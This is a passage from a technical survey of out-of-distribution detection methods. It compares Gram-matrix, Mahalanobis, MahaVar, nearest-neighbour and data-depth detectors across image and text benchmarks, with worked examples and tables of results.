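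The Gaussian version was better on some of the harder pairs. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it had an FPR95 of 5.1% on the ResNet, compared with 14.5% for the ranges. The range method scores all values within a range as equally normal, so it misses an input whose entries are all slightly unusual but still within their ranges.

#### Extremes, storage and the predicted class

Minima and maxima depend on the number of training images. If a new ID image comes from the same distribution as the $n$ training images of its class, the probability that a given entry falls outside the range is $2/(n+1)$, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is 0.04% with CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per class, 0.4% with CIFAR-100's 500, and 18% with ten images. A single odd training image can also permanently widen a range.

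Storage grows quickly with the number of channels and classes. The Gram matrix for a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, so storing the minimum and maximum of each for ten orders and 1,000 classes takes about 2.6 billion numbers. Summing each row first reduces this to about 10 million. The main results use these row sums, which changed performance by less than half a percentage point.

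The method also relies on the predicted class. If the classifier mistakes an ID cat for a dog, the detector compares the image with the ranges for dogs, which may raise the image's deviation. The threshold then has to be higher to accept such images. This matters more on CIFAR-100, where a typical ResNet-18 misclassifies 23% of test images, than on CIFAR-10, where it misclassifies 5%.

#### Activation size as a signal

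Mahalanobis++ discards the length of the feature vector, but Gram entries depend strongly on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation multiplies every entry by four at every order. In the two-channel example, this would raise the total deviation from 0.73 to about 12.3.

If activations cannot be negative, an entry below its range deviates by at most 1, while an entry above it can deviate by any amount. If an entry is zero for even one training image, no image can fall below that entry's range. The method should therefore be better at detecting unusually strong activations than unusually weak ones, which black images often cause.

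An ablation suggests that much of the method's performance comes from activation size. The average FPR95 was 4.6% with only the diagonal entries, which measure the strength of single channels, and 4.3% with the whole matrix. The products of different channels, which capture patterns that occur together, added very little.

The method also worked on fully connected networks. Their layers have no positions to sum over, so each Gram entry is the product of two activations, and for non-negative activations all ten orders are identical. On a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, the method had an FPR95 of 6.5% for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), compared with 55.1% for the largest softmax probability.

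### The original comparison with Mahalanobis

Sastry and Oore compared their detector with the full multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues' method, which was tuned on images from the OOD set. The table gives the FPR95 for some of the pairs.

| Network and ID data | OOD set | Softmax | Mahalanobis, tuned | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 49.5% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.8% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
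| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7% | 8.1% | 19.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 73.3% | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| ResNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 1.6% | 14.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 58.4% | 67.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 59.7% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 87.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 92.3% | 89.4% |

Sastry and Oore report that the Gram detector beat all the competing methods on 15 of the 24 pairs in their main comparison, tied on six and came second on three. This is impressive for a method that saw no OOD images. However, that comparison leaves out the four near-OOD pairs at the bottom of the table, on which the Gram detector did worse than even the largest softmax probability. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that it doesn't perform well on near-OOD images.

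A likely explanation is that the signal comes from the early layers, which respond mainly to colours, edges and textures that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share. Among detectors built from one block of the network at a time, those using early blocks separated ID from OOD images best in every case. Higher-order Gram matrices helped in 24 of 28 cases but made detection worse on both networks with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD.

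Sensitivity to texture may have made some of the far-OOD tests too easy. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 3.4% on LSUN scene photographs shrunk to CIFAR size, but 35.2% on small crops from the same collection. Shrinking an image can leave traces that a texture detector would pick up, although the crops also differ in content from the shrunken photographs.

### Later benchmarks

The Gram detector did much worse in OpenOOD v1.5, where Zhang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and ResNet-18s for the other datasets. The table compares its AUROC with the Mahalanobis detector's.

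| ID data | Near-OOD, Gram | Near-OOD, Mahalanobis | Far-OOD, Gram | Far-OOD, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 84.2% | 71.7% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 58.7% | 73.4% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 67.7% | 61.9% | 71.2% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | 61.7% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 74.3% |

The weak near-OOD results on CIFAR agree with the original study, but the far-OOD results are hard to reconcile with it. The far group for CIFAR-10 includes SVHN and Textures, on which Sastry and Oore reported average FPR95s of about 4% and 15%. Differences in the network, choice of layers or implementation could be responsible.

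The Gram detector did better on *ICONIC-444* (2026), a newer benchmark with 3.1 million images. Its average FPR95 was 14.0%, compared with 32.3% for the Mahalanobis detector and 29.1% for nearest neighbours. It led in every group of OOD images, including near-OOD, where its FPR95 was 35.7%, compared with 48.2% and 43.8%. These averages vary a lot, and the Gram detector's near-OOD figure has a reported spread of 24 points. Still, the method's ranking clearly depends on the images and the network, so its low scores in OpenOOD don't establish that it performs poorly in general.

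Some of the Gram matrix method's success may come from using early layers rather than from the Gram matrices themselves. In one test from the medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers had a near-OOD AUROC of 91.8%, compared with 63.2% for the usual version. But it also separated ordinary ID images from ID images whose appearance had changed, with an AUROC of 99.2%. This sensitivity is a drawback if a hospital wants its system to accept images from a different scanner.

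### The variance of the distances to all classes

*MahaVar* uses the distances to all classes, not only the smallest. It starts from Mahalanobis++ and subtracts a multiple of the variance of the distances over the classes:

$$\min_c D_c(\hat z)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[D_c(\hat z)\big].$$

A high score indicates an OOD image. The idea is that an ID image is close to one class and far from the others, whereas an OOD image is about equally far from every class. If one image has distances 5, 14 and 14 to three classes and another has 5, 6 and 7, the ordinary detector gives both a score of 5. The variances of these distances are 18 and 0.67, so subtracting $\alpha=0.1$ times the variance gives new scores of 3.2 and 4.9.

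#### The argument from neural collapse

The theoretical case rests on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When training continues well after the training error reaches zero, the features of each class converge towards their mean, and the class means become equally distant from one another, so three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.

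Suppose that the squared distance between any two of the $C$ class means is $K^2$. An ID input at its own class mean then has distance 0 to that class and $K^2$ to the other $C-1$. The variance is

$$\frac{C-1}{C}K^4-\Big(\frac{C-1}{C}K^2\Big)^2=\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

If an input is equally far from all the class means, its distances to them have zero variance. If the features are centred and have length 1 and the class means have norm $R$, the variance of the squared Euclidean distances is $4R^2\rho/(C-1)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the directions spanned by the class means. The variance term therefore favours inputs whose features lie more in the directions that separate the classes.

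*MahaVar* proves that ID inputs have a higher variance than OOD inputs, but only under restrictive conditions. One theorem requires an OOD feature vector to be almost perpendicular to every class mean, with an inner product below about 0.03 for 1,000 classes. The paper also shows that the smallest distance already ranks such inputs correctly. A second result drops this requirement but assumes that ID features lie entirely in the span of the class means. The paper's measurements confirm a weaker claim, that the average $\rho$ was higher for ID than for OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes.

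#### Results

The table gives the mean FPR95 over five OOD sets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR, with nearest neighbours for comparison.

| ID data and network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | With variance term | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 83.9% | 45.1% | 41.3% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.3% | 48.3% | 44.5% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 48.4% | 48.9% | 48.5% | 67.4% |
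| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 66.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 90.7% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 78.7% |

The variance term improved the average on all five networks, but on four of them it helped much less than normalization did. It works only as an addition, since the variance alone had a mean FPR95 of 88.9% on ImageNet. It can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the FPR95 rose from 60.2% to 83.9%.

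The small gain on the ViT fits the theory, because 1,000 equally spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions and the ViT has 768 features. *MahaVar* suggests using the term when there are at least about as many features as classes, though three ImageNet networks are too few to establish a rule. A result on the ResNet-50 fits the theory less well. The theorems comparing ID with OOD inputs assume that the overall mean is subtracted before normalizing, but the detector skips this step, and adding it raised the FPR95 from 41.3% to 55.2%.

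The comparison with Mahalanobis++ also gives the new method an advantage because $\alpha$ is set using OOD validation images. For ImageNet, these images come from OpenImages-O, which also supplies one of the test sets. A variant that divides the variance by the smallest distance needs no $\alpha$ and had a slightly lower FPR95 (40.0%) on the ResNet-50. If that result holds on other networks, the variant would be the more practical choice.

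### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. It L2-normalizes the features and uses the distance from the test feature to the $k$-th closest training feature as the score. With $k=3$ and neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.5.

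In principle, the method can handle heavy tails, separate subgroups and unequal spreads, because it fits no density and needs no class labels. However, it has to keep the training features. For ImageNet with 1,024 features per image, that means storing about 1.3 billion numbers, compared with about 1.5 million for the class means and shared covariance. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search takes only milliseconds even with billions of images.

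In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 ImageNet networks, nearest neighbours had a mean FPR95 of 48.9%, against 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. In the *MahaVar* experiments, nearest neighbours also did much worse than Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but slightly better on CIFAR-10. Those experiments kept only 1% of the training images, or about 13 per ImageNet class, which may have worsened the nearest-neighbour results.

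The gap likely arises because Euclidean distance ignores differences in variance between directions. Suppose that ID features have variance 1 in 100 directions and 0.01 in another 100, and that an OOD input is shifted by 0.3 in each of the low-variance directions. The squared Euclidean distance between two ID samples averages 202, with a standard deviation of about 28, and the shift adds only 9. The squared Mahalanobis distance of ID samples averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20, and the shift adds 900. An imperfect Gaussian can therefore beat a method without distributional assumptions if the Gaussian's covariance captures which directions normally vary little.

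### Data depth for text

Data depth measures how central a point is in a distribution, with higher values nearer the middle. The Mahalanobis distance becomes a depth after a simple rescaling. Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, propose a different depth, the integrated rank-weighted depth, for text classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa. They object that the Mahalanobis detector uses only the last layer and has to invert a covariance matrix.

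Their depth projects the features onto random directions $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and uses only the rank of the test feature along each one:

$$\mathrm{depth}(z)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\min\{\hat F_k(u_k^\top z),\,1-\hat F_k(u_k^\top z)\},$$

where $\hat F_k$ gives the share of training features with a smaller or equal projection. A point with 20% of the training features below it and 80% above contributes 0.2. The median contributes 0.5, and a point beyond all the training features contributes zero.

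Using ranks makes the score resistant to extreme values, since moving an outlier further out does not change it. For the same reason, the depth is the same for a test input just beyond the training data and one far beyond it along a given direction. Random directions also mix high-variance and low-variance features. In the 200-dimensional example, the shift moves a typical projection by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so the depth would hardly change.

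*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compared this depth with Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity at every layer of a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For all three scores, the best layer varied with the OOD dataset and was rarely the last.
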